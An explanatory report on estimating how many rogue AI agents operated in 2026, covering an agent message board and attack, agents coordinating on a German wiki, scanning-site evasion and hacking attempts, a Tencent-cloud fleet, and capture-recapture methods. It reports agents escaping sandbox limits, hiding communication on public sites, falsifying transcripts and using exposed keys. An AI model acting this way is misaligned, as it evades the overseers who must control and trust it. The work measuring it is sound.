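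The test matched 99 of the 100 sampled messages to known agents, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 94.6% to almost 100% for the true share. This is the share of messages covered, which can differ from the share of agents. The 1,200 agents wrote about 63,000 messages, or roughly 53 each. If unknown agents wrote 1% of the messages, about a dozen agents are missing at that rate, or about 126 if they wrote only five messages each.

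The same kind of test had already shown a much larger gap. On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In OpenAI's larger version of the test, these covered roughly 30% of the messages about the attack. Dividing 285 by 0.3 gives an estimate of 950 agents. The later search found about 1,200 on the board and 700 in the attack, so the estimate would have been roughly the right size but matched neither figure. It is only a rough estimate because the 30% is a share of messages, not agents, and the busiest agents were not necessarily the easiest to find.

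Some activity was missing for other reasons. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages agents sent through that server, but the agents also used other boards and outside services. OpenAI had replaced the server on 6 July, which erased an earlier board. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions that agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small test. The investigators saw no sign that an agent had removed itself from the records, which would have made the count too low, but they couldn't rule it out.

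The count's main limitation is that the investigation covered only one week in detail. OpenAI's researchers told the team that agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. A later group of agents found the same board after 13 July, and agents went on to compromise parts of OpenAI's systems. These events were outside the investigation's scope, so although 1,200 is a good count of one swarm in one week, it is a poor estimate of how many of OpenAI's agents went rogue in 2026.

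### What the companies have disclosed since

Developers have published few other counts of agents. In September, Chan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* that OpenAI had released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, all from training or evaluation. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own notes to ignore its normal constraints. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. OpenAI released the reports under a new framework for tracking and disclosing such cases. An analyst quoted by Chan welcomed the framework but pointed out that it remained "internal and voluntary".

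News outlets described the six reports differently. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) uses a neutral term, whereas *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) classes all six as rogue-agent incidents. A model that writes itself odd notes has not necessarily taken an unauthorised action, so anyone counting rogue agents would have to read each report before adding it to the total.

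Other companies counted the organisations or systems affected. Anthropic said in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC News report that Google said one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three systems. Six reports, three organisations and three systems can't be added together because they are different units, and none of these figures measures how many agents took part.

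The largest figure, the tens of thousands of incidents that Axios reported in September, is also the least clearly defined. If each agent run counts as an incident, 20,000 incidents could come from about 17 swarms the size of the one on the Hugging Face board. They could also be 20,000 unconnected cases, or mostly false alarms from an automatic search. Outsiders can't derive even a lower bound from the figure without knowing how the companies searched, what they counted as an incident and how many incidents they confirmed on inspection.

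### The German wiki

The best-documented swarm outsiders have found used DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts by agents. The agents had been looking up facts online in timed tests and were not supposed to be able to write to the internet. They used the wiki to share answers and discuss ways around their restrictions.

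According to Techzine, the researchers came across the wiki in late August while looking into unauthorised agent behaviour. They recognised the writers as agents, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, because the posts appeared faster than people could write them and concentrated on the sort of technical question AI companies use in tests. The writers also called themselves and one another agents.

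Agents' edits were easier to identify on DSEwiki than they would have been almost anywhere else, because people had edited the site only 20 times in the previous ten years. Nearly every new edit was therefore suspicious, whereas a model host has to find a few rogue runs among many legitimate ones. Even if the researchers had mistaken all 20 human edits for agents' edits, the total would hardly have changed.

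It was harder to tell whose agents they were. About half had names that suggested OpenAI, but an agent can use any name. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* adds that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, as do many other companies. The timing was better evidence. Internet addresses connected with OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped the next day, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. Public records could not have settled the question, but OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

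In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face and kept it out of METR's investigation. The visits in June support the first claim. On the second, the period METR could examine began on 26 June, four days after the agents had largely stopped using the wiki. OpenAI said it chose that date because an agent first gained administrator access that day to the server later used as a message board. The date was sensible for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but it meant that nobody independent compared the wiki posts with OpenAI's transcripts.

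The agents on the wiki were probably not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Von Arx's team considers them a separate swarm, and the dates are consistent with that, since the last known wiki edits came five days before the first transcripts in METR's data. If OpenAI publishes a count of the wiki agents, adding it to METR's 1,200 would probably count few runs twice.

### Why the wiki figures differ

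Published counts of edits, posts or messages on the wiki range from more than 15,000 to about 18,000. Techzine, following Reuters, reports more than 15,000 edits. ICTbusiness reports nearly 17,000 edits and about 18,000 posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages from 3,700 distinct names over six weeks.

These differences probably have several causes. The agents used more than one wiki, so a total for all of them will exceed DSEwiki's. DSEwiki saved every edit of more than 64 characters, while another wiki, Fractal, saved those of more than 100. Some deleted pages are permanently lost, and Von Arx's team rebuilt others from the edit history. Counts of posts and edits also differ because one edit can add several messages to a page, and one message can take several edits if its author corrects it. At least one agent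 made a backup page when it noticed the site's administrator deleting pages, which would have added an edit but possibly no new message. The researchers also had to decide which edits came from agents, and they left out the rest.

The saved edits leave out short edits and deleted pages, so the agents made at least that many edits if the researchers identified the authors correctly. There could be far fewer agents than edits, because one agent could have made a great many of them.

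Counting names has the same problem as counting internet addresses, because one agent can use several and several agents can share one. If each agent used three names and no two agents shared one, the 3,700 names would represent about 1,230 agents. If each agent used only one name but two agents shared every name, they would represent 7,400.

On the wiki, an agent could easily have chosen a new name for each question it had to answer, and many runs of the same model could have independently picked a plain name such as "OpenAIResearcher". Some agents also posed as the site's moderators. On the Hugging Face board, a name usually belonged to one agent, but agents there ran for days and used their names to get replies. It is uncertain whether the wiki's agents, which were taking a test with time limits of around a minute for some questions, used names as consistently.

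Post counts don't give a reliable number of agents either, because posts per agent vary too much. Three hours after the first message on the Hugging Face board, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages, or about 22 each. Over the whole period, the average was about 53 messages per agent. For 18,000 wiki posts, the first average gives about 800 agents and the second about 340. The names on the wiki averaged only five posts each. These calculations also omit agents that read the answers without posting.

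Even a correct count of agents would not show how many were active at once. One test that the researchers describe took about an hour, including a long break between the first question and the later ones. If each of the 3,700 names was a single run of that length, and all the runs took place in the busiest week, from 16 to 22 June, an average of 22 agents were active at once. If each run lasted a day, the average was about 530. News reports of "thousands of agents" on the wiki could describe either situation.

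OpenAI could settle most of this with the method METR used. It could draw a few hundred wiki posts at random, trace each one to the run that produced it, and count how many names each run used and how many runs shared each name. That would require transcripts from May and June, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it has done this.

### More websites

The wiki turned out to be one of many sites. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, noted hints of activity on many other wikis on the day of publication. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers followed up on these hints. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases in the published posts. Within hours he was sharing sites that the original report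 hadn't mentioned.

Wiedermann-Möller belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord. By 10 September the group said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most finds consisted of a handful of posts. Much of the activity had no independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not connect most of the sites with any company. The 14 sites are therefore leads of uneven quality.

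Other totals from the same week overlap with it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) quotes Reuters, which had data from six sets of investigators. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reports at least 12 more sites. Both Nolan and Axios mention a wiki that a teacher had set up for a chemistry class, so adding the lists would count that wiki twice. The overlap can also help to estimate how many sites nobody has found.

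Activity also varied widely between sites. Agents made close to 30 edits on the chemistry wiki between May and July, and left more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. At Vanderbilt University, a public statistics page showed that agents had requested a single news page tens of thousands of times. Requests, edits and messages take different amounts of effort, so the site with the highest count did not necessarily have the most agents.

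Searching for known names and phrases finds agents that resemble those already found, probably runs of the same models on similar tasks. It could miss an equally large swarm that wrote in another style or used a site that search engines don't index.

Site owners can see more than volunteers can, because their logs include visits and failed attempts that leave nothing on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) describes a search by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation found unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It published a list of the edits, nearly all of which were tests on pages that ordinary readers don't see. Even with its own records, the foundation could say only that it "believed" OpenAI ran the agents, and the list doesn't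 show how many agents made the edits.

### Thirty thousand scans

Transluce, an AI research organisation, found traces of agents in the public reports of urlquery.net, a website for checking whether links are dangerous. The website opens each submitted link and publishes a report on it. Agents used it to get round limits on their internet access. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents.

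Cable and colleagues sorted this evidence into two grades. The higher-confidence evidence begins on 6 March 2026 with an attempt to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The requests became more elaborate as simpler ones failed, which suggests a program working towards a goal. The moderate-confidence evidence goes back to bursts of activity in November 2025. Those requests were simpler, and Cable and colleagues are less sure that the same agents made them. A person with a script could have produced similar requests. A minimum based on the 30,000 would need to exclude the moderate-confidence scans.

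These grades concern whether the activity came from agents of the kind seen later. Cable and colleagues claim less about whose agents they were. In May and June the agents tried to hack three providers of public data: an Australian government health institute, the website Data USA and a library at the University of New Mexico. The team links the first two attempts to the swarm on the German wiki because the targets, tactics and timing match. Much of the activity on urlquery.net also collapsed on the day the wiki posts stopped, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the agents were unrelated. On the day the study came out, Australia's prime minister announced intrusions into government websites, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents were involved. OpenAI is a likely but unconfirmed source of the rest of the scans.

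Scans are a poor measure of the number of agents because one agent can submit dozens of links while working on a problem. The total also leaves out private scans, which the website doesn't publish. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) faced a similar limit in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, for which their company, Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours investigating the Australian case using only public data. They found signs of activity directed at more organisations, including the Mayo Clinic and two US government agencies. But some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that agents had seen sensitive data.

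### A fleet on Tencent's cloud

Five days after Transluce published its study, a new group of agents appeared on the same scanning website. Eicher and colleagues, writing for the Swarmchasers website, counted more than 2,600 attempts between 28 September and 8 October to extract data from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. Most of these attempts failed. The agents were trying to answer everyday questions, such as which entrance most visitors to a zoo use.

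The researchers call this a fleet because they found no evidence that the agents coordinated. Similar attempts could come from one agent trying again or from separate agents with the same question, since many ran in parallel and seemed to have been given some of the same material. The 2,600 attempts therefore suggest a busy operation but don't establish how many agents were involved.

The strongest evidence about who ran the agents concerns the machines they ran on. Their code came from a closed environment on the cloud service of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, and details of that environment were consistent with the systems behind Tencent's own AI models, called Hunyuan. But Tencent rents out its computers, so a customer with a similar setup could have run the agents. The agents' calendars suggested an East Asian time zone, which fits Tencent but rules out few other operators. Some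 of the agents said they were Claude, but the researchers think this was probably wrong, which shows that what agents call themselves can be unreliable. Investigators of the German wiki had to rely partly on such claims before OpenAI confirmed their guess.

The researchers call the agents rogue, but whether they were depends on what their operator had permitted, and nothing the researchers found shows that. The agents tried to get past Amap's protections and used access keys that other people had left exposed. The operator might have approved of this or asked only for the answers.

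Because the fleet was still running, the researchers could question its agents directly, which was impossible with the wiki. They put text on their website that human visitors couldn't see, offering to fetch data for agents, and then asked the agents that replied about themselves. One said that it was an automated research agent checking a map entry, and later that it was running in a restricted Tencent environment, but it refused to give further technical details. The method is similar to a botnet sensor, which receives an identifier that the malware sends automatically. However, an agent composes its answer, so it can be mistaken about itself or withhold information.

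### From activity to discovery

Outside researchers usually found agents long after the agents had become active. The table gives the time between the earliest known activity and the first public report.

| Activity | Earliest known | First public report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans on urlquery.net (higher confidence) | 6 March | 23 September | 201 days |
| Traffic to Wikimedia | May | 5 October | about 4 to 5 months |
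| German wiki | 24 May | 4 September | 103 days |
| Hugging Face message board and attack | 8 July | July | 23 days at most |
| Fleet on Tencent's cloud | 28 September | 4 October | 6 days |

Including the moderate-confidence scans would extend the longest delay to about ten months. The German wiki had been quiet for two months when Von Arx's team found it, so the team could describe the traces left there but could not observe active agents. Reliable counts also tend to come well after an incident is reported. The public knew of the Hugging Face attack in July, but METR did not publish its figures until 26 August.

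The delays fall steadily down the table, partly because recent activity can appear in it only if it was reported quickly. As of early December 2026, activity that began on 28 September had to be reported within ten weeks to be included, and autumn activity that takes longer to discover is still missing. Researchers have probably become faster on urlquery.net, where they now know what to look for, but that doesn't mean they are faster elsewhere.

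Reporting delays also distort comparisons between months. Epidemiologists correct for the same problem in counts of recent infections by dividing the cases known so far by the share normally known by then. If a quarter of agent incidents become public within 60 days, three known incidents from 60 days ago suggest 12 in total. Five delays are far too few to estimate that share, especially since they come from investigations that differed in almost every respect. The correction would also miss incidents that nobody ever finds. For now, a fall in reported incidents over the most recent few months isn't good evidence of a fall in activity.

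### After the publicity

Publishing the traces made later ones harder to interpret. Von Arx's team let anyone download the wiki posts, including the names and phrases that Wiedermann-Möller's agent had used to find new sites. Others could then check the work, but hoaxers also had material for a convincing fake. A search for the same names and phrases could also pick up jokes, copies of the original posts and tests by other researchers. Wiki posts lack identifiers like those Torpig's investigators used to remove other researchers' machines from their count.

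The date of a post is the best simple safeguard against imitations, because an edit that a website's own server recorded in June can't be an imitation of something published in September. Later traces need other support, such as a link to a particular company's machines or confirmation from the company itself. Transluce's latest evidence, from 16 September, needs this support because the wiki posts had been public for 12 days by then, but the earlier scans don't.

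Eicher and colleagues published their first account of the Tencent fleet while it was still running, and soon afterwards a message in one of the places where the agents stored their results seemed to refer to that account. From then on, the agents could have known about the investigation. The researchers' own hidden text had also prompted some of the messages they received. For both reasons, attempts recorded before 4 October are better evidence of how the fleet normally behaved than later ones.

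## Estimating missed cases from overlapping lists and repeat sightings

When two people search separately for the same kind of thing, the less their finds overlap, the more they have probably missed. Capture-recapture uses this overlap to estimate the size of a population from incomplete lists. Biologists used it to count fish by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking how many marked fish turned up in the next. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces similar reasoning back to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661.

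The method could work for agents that have no common contact point, because it doesn't require a sinkhole or a developer's logs. It does require at least two lists made separately, or one list that records repeat sightings.

### Two lists

Suppose Team A and Team B are both looking for websites where rogue agents have left messages. There are *N* such sites. Team A finds *n*1 of them, Team B finds *n*2, and *m* sites are on both lists. If the sites on Team B's list are no easier or harder for Team A to find than any others, Team A should have found the same share of Team B's sites as of all sites:

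*m* / *n*2 = *n*1 / *N*, so *N* = *n*1 × *n*2 / *m*.

Team B's list therefore measures Team A's chance of detecting a case. METR's investigators used the same principle when they drew 100 messages from the Hugging Face board and checked how many they could trace to their transcripts.

Suppose Team A finds 60 sites and Team B finds 40, with 24 on both lists. Team A found 24 of Team B's 40 sites, or 60%. If Team A also found 60% of all sites, the total is 100. The teams found 76 different sites between them, so they missed an estimated 24.

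The formula tends to give too high a result when the overlap is small, and it fails completely when there is no overlap. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

*N* = (*n*1 + 1) × (*n*2 + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

Here it gives about 99. The usual formula for chance error puts the 95% confidence interval at about 81 to 117.

A study in Zambia, *Estimating the Population Size of People Who Inject Drugs*, used this method. In Livingstone, researchers gave an object to each of 383 people who inject drugs. They later sampled 411 people, of whom 99 said they had received an object the first time. The simple formula gives a population of about 1,590.

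### What can go wrong with two lists

The formula assumes a closed population, meaning that no members join or leave between the two lists, but agents can easily violate this assumption. Suppose 100 agents are running when Team A looks, and half of them have been replaced by new ones when Team B looks. With the same detection rates as before, the expected overlap falls from 24 to 12 and the estimate rises to 200, although only 100 agents were running at each time and only 150 had run in total. If every agent had been replaced, there would be no overlap. Websites, accounts and operators usually last longer than agent runs, so they are better units to count with this method.

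The method also assumes that researchers can tell when two lists contain the same case, and the estimate can depend heavily on how they decide this. *Capture-Recapture Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, which also covered female sex workers, reports that researchers in the town of Tororo, Uganda, sampled 59 of these women and later 146. Sixteen women counted as recaptured if they could show the object they had received or pick it out from pictures, but only three did if they had to show it. The simple formula gives about 540 women under the first rule and 2,870 under the second.

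Agents that change names would cause the same problem, since each missed match raises the estimate. Stolen weights are a harder case because copies of a file are identical, so two reports of the same stolen model could refer to one copy or two. Researchers would have to match the machines or the operators instead of the weights.

The choice of unit can change the estimate even when the matching is good. In 2007, Rhiannon Weaver and Michael Collins compared two lists of phishing sites, which are fake websites that collect passwords. They grouped related sites into scams and, separately, into blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses. They estimated that the lists had caught about 40% of the scams but about 80% of the address blocks, so the lists would have looked much more complete to someone blocking addresses than to someone counting scams.

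The method also assumes that every case is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 conspicuous sites, which each team has an 80% chance of finding, and 100 obscure ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each team will find about 90 sites, with about 65 in common, and the estimate will be about 125 instead of 200. Both lists consist mainly of conspicuous sites, so the overlap makes the search look more thorough than it was. Binette and Steorts proved that when cases more likely to appear on one list are also more likely to appear on the other, a two-list estimate will be too low in large samples. A government that keeps a stolen model on disconnected machines has almost no chance of appearing on any list, so the estimate effectively leaves it out.

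The lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one must not change the chance of being on the other. The invented example can be laid out as a table, where *x* is the number of sites that neither team found.

| | On Team B's list | Not on Team B's list |
|---|---|---|
| On Team A's list | 24 | 36 |
| Not on Team A's list | 16 | *x* |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the lists are connected. It is the odds that Team B has a site if Team A has it, divided by the odds that Team B has a site if Team A doesn't. Here it equals 24*x* / (36 × 16), so *x* is 24 times the odds ratio.

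| Odds ratio | Missed sites | All sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 88 |
| 1 (independent) | 24 | 100 |
| 3 | 72 | 148 |

The three known counts are the same in every row, so the teams can't tell from their lists which row is right. The total of 148 is also well outside the 95% interval, because that interval allows only for chance.

The odds ratio is likely to be above one if the teams share tips or search the same places, and below one if they divide the work. *Using Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate the Population of People Who Inject Drugs* describes a study in Washington, DC, that recruited its first sample through two needle-exchange services, then focused its second on people who didn't use such services. This reached people the services would have missed, but it also made overlap less likely, which would raise a simple estimate.

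### Three or more lists

A third list lets researchers measure some of the connections between lists. Three lists give eight combinations, such as "on lists 1 and 3 but not on 2", and researchers can count the cases in all but the eighth, "on no list".

In a log-linear model, the logarithm of each expected count is a sum of terms. With three lists, one term sets the overall scale, and each list has a term for how many cases it catches. Each pair of lists can also have a term for overlapping more or less than chance would produce, and a last term allows the connection between two lists to differ according to whether a case is on the third. That makes eight terms to estimate from only seven counts. With all possible terms included, there is always one more term than there are counts, however many lists are used. Five lists, for example, give 31 counts for 32 terms.

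Researchers usually set the last term to zero. With three lists, this means assuming that the odds ratio between any two lists is the same for cases on the third list as for cases off it. Writing *x*101 for the number of cases on lists 1 and 3 but not on 2, and so on, the number on no list is then

*x*000 = (*x*111 × *x*100 × *x*010 × *x*001) / (*x*110 × *x*101 × *x*011).

This is a weaker assumption than full independence, but it can't be tested from the lists either. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show why by splitting the problem in two. The first part is how the observed cases are spread over the combinations of lists, and a model of this can be checked against the data. The second part is how many cases there are and how likely each was to escape every list. The only data on these two unknowns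 is one number, the total observed. A population of 200 with a 50% chance of escaping and a population of 1,000 with a 90% chance fit a hundred observed cases almost equally well.

Analysts therefore have to add an assumption that links the observed cases to the unobserved ones. Two models can fit the observed counts equally well and still give estimates that are arbitrarily far apart, and collecting more cases from the same lists won't reduce the difference. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that analysts who can't justify such an assumption for their data should not publish an estimate. This rule is demanding but probably right for rogue agents, since nobody yet has much experience of how agents come to be on several lists.

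### Drug users and referrals

In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) show how far apart such estimates can be. They analysed three official lists of people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10, covering those in treatment, those arrested for possession and those on probation. The lists held 192,551 different people between them. Four models perfectly fitted the seven counts of people found on each possible combination of lists.

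| Assumption about people on no list | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 95,400 | 288,000 |
| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 180,600 | 373,200 |
| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 211,500 | 404,000 |
| No three-way term | 734,500 | 927,000 |

Researchers usually drop the three-way term, which here produces the highest estimate. That estimate implies that 2.7% of people aged 15 to 64 in England used heroin or crack, which experts considered infeasible. It was more than three times the published estimate, but its 95% confidence interval, 840,700 to 1,024,800, did not indicate a problem. Adding a list of prisoners worsened the problem by raising the best-fitting model's estimate to 1.6 million.

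One likely cause was referral. Police and probation officers send drug users to treatment, so the same person can appear on two lists after only one organisation has found them. Jones and colleagues call such people "precaptured", because their second appearance gives no information about how many others exist. In the example with 60 and 40 sites, suppose Team A passes on 20 of the sites that only it had found, and Team B adds them to its list. Both lists now have 60 sites, with 44 in common. Neither team has found a new site, but the estimated total falls from 100 to 82, and the estimated number of missed sites falls from 24 to six.

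With three lists, referrals can make the estimate too high or too low. Jones and colleagues made two artificial data sets of 200,000 people each and built referrals into both. The standard model estimated 60,400 missing people in the first data set, where there were 86,600, and 163,700 in the second, where there were 57,100. A model that followed the referral routes in the second data set came within a few hundred of the right total, but they could build it only because they had invented the routes. They thought the connections in the real English data were too complicated to estimate without more information.

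Reports of rogue agents are likely to spread in similar ways. A security company that finds an agent may warn the company hosting the model, which may warn other hosts and a government agency. The four resulting lists would overlap heavily, so a naive estimate of the number of missed agents would be close to zero.

### The dispute over slavery in the UK

The most scrutinised estimate is of the number of modern slavery victims in the UK. In *Modern Slavery* (2014), Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, started with 2,744 potential victims known to the National Crime Agency in 2013. He sorted them into five lists by who had reported them: local authorities, non-governmental organisations such as charities, the police and the crime agency, other government bodies, and the public. Only 221 people were on more than one list. From these overlaps he estimated that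 there were 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in all, about three quarters of them unknown to the agency.

Silverman's model included six of the ten possible connections between pairs of lists. People known to a local authority were more likely than others to be known to the police or a charity, perhaps because these organisations referred cases to one another. People reported by the public were less likely to appear on most other lists, perhaps because the public's reports lacked detail. Some of those people may have been on other lists under a different description, which would make the estimate too high. Silverman repeated the analysis without the public's reports and got nearly the same result.

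He described the findings as tentative, but they formed part of the government's strategy leading to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. By 2018 the Home Office was calling the figure the most robust estimate to date.

Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the same data in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* and got very different results depending on which terms they included. Multiple systems estimation is another name for capture-recapture with several lists.

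| Terms in the model | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six pairs, chosen by adding terms one at a time | 11,313 | 9,889 to 13,063 |
| All ten pairs | 11,233 | 6,155 to 20,761 |
| Pairs and threes, chosen by removing terms one at a time | 5,552 | 4,407 to 7,485 |
| All pairs and all threes | 3,392 | 2,751 to 64,373 |

Their first objection was that Silverman had used the data to choose the terms and then calculated the interval as if he had known the right terms in advance. To see how much this mattered, they generated 10,000 artificial data sets in which the true number of missing victims was 8,432. Only 39.1% of the 95% intervals contained the true number when they chose terms as Silverman had, compared with 94.4% when they included all ten pairs.

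Whitehead and colleagues also objected that Silverman had left out three-way terms. They could find no way to explain in ordinary language what this assumed, so policymakers couldn't judge whether it was reasonable. Adding terms and removing terms are both standard ways to build a model, but for the UK the two methods gave intervals that didn't overlap. Estimates of the number of trafficking victims in the Netherlands in 2014 also disagreed. One analysis gave 17,812 and a later one gave 7,840, and their intervals didn't overlap.

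Supporters of the method answered in a letter, and the critics replied in Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2020), *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”*. The supporters defended choosing a simple model as normal practice and said the critics' reasoning would discredit all statistical modelling. They also thought the artificial data should have come from a model without the connections Silverman had found insignificant. The critics responded that a sound method should work whatever the truth is.

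The two sides have moved closer on the first objection. Silverman later published an interval of 9,300 to 14,300 that allows for the choice of terms, and the critics accept that this approach is more promising than they had expected. The objection about three-way terms still stands. Silverman acknowledges in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* that a few of the models he could have used give noticeably different totals, and that another method of choosing a model might select one of them.

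Binette and Steorts tested the method against known totals. The local authorities' list contained 94 people, 40 of whom were also on other lists. Binette and Steorts ignored the remaining 54 and tried to estimate the total of 94 from overlaps among the 40. They repeated this with other lists from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia, for 11 tests in all. Excluding one test with no overlaps, the best method's estimates were typically about 15% too low, and its 95% intervals contained the true total 90% of the time.

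They called these results highly encouraging. But everyone in the tests was on at least one official list, so the tests can't show how well the method works for people whom no organisation ever meets. Binette and Steorts also found that the narrow interval one widely used program gave for the UK was a fluke. Adding or removing only a few cases widened it to between four and 12 times the number of known victims, or roughly 11,000 to 33,000. If the critics' lower figures are included, the UK data are compatible with about 5,000 to 30,000 victims. That range is far less precise than the published one, but it still makes it likely that the authorities were missing a large share of victims.

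The official position has changed more than once. In March 2020 the UK's Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the method. Silverman (2020), in *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK*, agreed that a repeat would probably not give a meaningful comparison, partly because the new law had changed how victims came to be recorded. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), a review by researchers at the University of Nottingham, recommended using the method again every three years and described it as the cheapest and least biased way to estimate the total. This endorsement is not fully independent, because Silverman was a professor at Nottingham in 2020.

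The review also reports 19,125 referrals of potential victims in 2024, well above the estimated total for 2013. The earlier estimate could still be right, because the law now covers more offences and the authorities have become better at finding victims. But this weakens the critics' suggestion to track known cases instead of estimating the hidden total, since the number of known cases can also rise because people are looking harder.

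Critics also point out that trafficked people often travel with family or friends, so finding one may mean finding them all. The models treat each person as a separate find, which makes the intervals too narrow. The same problem arises with agents. An investigator who discovers one message board may add a thousand agents to a list at once, and treating them as a thousand separate finds would make the estimate look much more precise than it is. For agents that work in swarms, researchers should count boards or swarms rather than individual agents.

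### One list with repeat sightings

Sometimes there is only one list, but it records how often each case was seen. If many cases were seen only once, that suggests many more were never seen, but if nearly all were seen several times, the list is probably close to complete.

Let *f*1 be the number of cases seen exactly once and *f*2 the number seen exactly twice. If sightings happen independently and every case has the same average number of sightings, λ, the Poisson distribution gives the expected numbers of cases seen zero, one and two times:

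*N*e^−λ, *N*λe^−λ and *N*λ²e^−λ / 2.

Squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice leaves *N*e^−λ, which is the number never seen. If *n* is the number of different cases on the list, the estimated total is therefore

*n* + *f*1² / (2 × *f*2).

This is Chao's estimator. It underestimates the total on average when some cases are harder to see than others, because the hardest cases make up a larger share of the unseen group than of the list. It is therefore a lower bound on the total, although chance can push it too high in a small sample.

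Zelterman's estimator uses the same two counts to estimate the average number of sightings per case, λ = 2 × *f*2 / *f*1. It then divides *n* by the chance that a case is seen at least once, 1 − e^−λ. Both methods estimate the number of missed cases from those seen once or twice, because cases seen many times are a poor guide to those never seen.

Suppose a list has 40 sites, of which 20 were seen once, ten twice and ten more often. Chao's formula gives an estimated total of 40 + 400 / 20 = 60. In Zelterman's, λ is one, so a site has about a 63% chance of being seen at least once, and the estimated total is 40 / 0.632, or about 63.

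Peter van der Heijden and colleagues used counts of this kind in a 2003 study of undocumented immigrants in four Dutch cities. Police had records of apprehending 1,880 people, 1,645 of them once and 183 twice. Chao's formula gives about 9,270 people and Zelterman's about 9,420. The researchers' own model, which let the chance of being apprehended vary with characteristics such as age and nationality, gave about 12,700. A higher figure would be expected if Chao's is a lower bound, but the model's 95% interval ran from about 7,200 to 18,200, so the difference could also be due to chance.

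The Dutch study used only people whom the police could not effectively expel. Somebody who has left the country can't be apprehended there again, so including such people would have inflated the number seen once. Likewise, a model host that bans every account it catches will see nearly all of them exactly once, even if few accounts go uncaught. Chao's formula would then give a huge total that is no longer a lower bound. A host could use the formula for accounts that it flags but leaves open for a while, or for operators that it can recognise when they return with new accounts.

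Publicity has the opposite effect, making the list look more complete than it is. After one person reports a site, others look at it, and the site collects several sightings that all come from one discovery.

### Thirty agent sites

The websites where agents left messages in 2026 are the nearest thing to a capture-recapture data set on rogue agents. By the end of September, researchers had published a list of 30 such sites. The team behind the original report on the German wiki had found 18 of them, and volunteers the other 12. The list had grown quickly, since Axios had counted ten additions to the report earlier that month.

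With *n*1 = 18, *n*2 = 12 and no overlap, the two-list formula divides by zero. Chapman's correction gives 19 × 13 / 1 − 1 = 246. If the 30 sites are treated as a single list, with one finder per site, a version of Chao's formula adjusted for small counts gives 465. Neither figure is a meaningful estimate, because the lack of overlap comes from how people reported their finds. The volunteers were looking for sites that the report had left out, so they had no reason to submit one it already included.

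The volunteers probably came across some of the 18 known sites, but nobody published how many. If they found *r* of those 18 as well as the 12 new ones, the estimated total would be 18 + 216 / *r*.

| Known sites the volunteers also found | Estimated total | Missed by everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 126 | 96 |
| 6 | 54 | 24 |
| 12 | 36 | 6 |
| 17 | 31 | 1 |

The missing number thus decides whether the published list was nearly complete or covered about a quarter of the sites.

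Even if the volunteers had kept that number, the estimate would probably be too low, because they searched with names and phrases from the paper's own data. Such a search is most likely to find the known sites, followed by sites that resemble them. If this gave the lists an odds ratio of three, six shared sites would imply 72 missed sites instead of 24, for a total of 102 sites. The two faults bias the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

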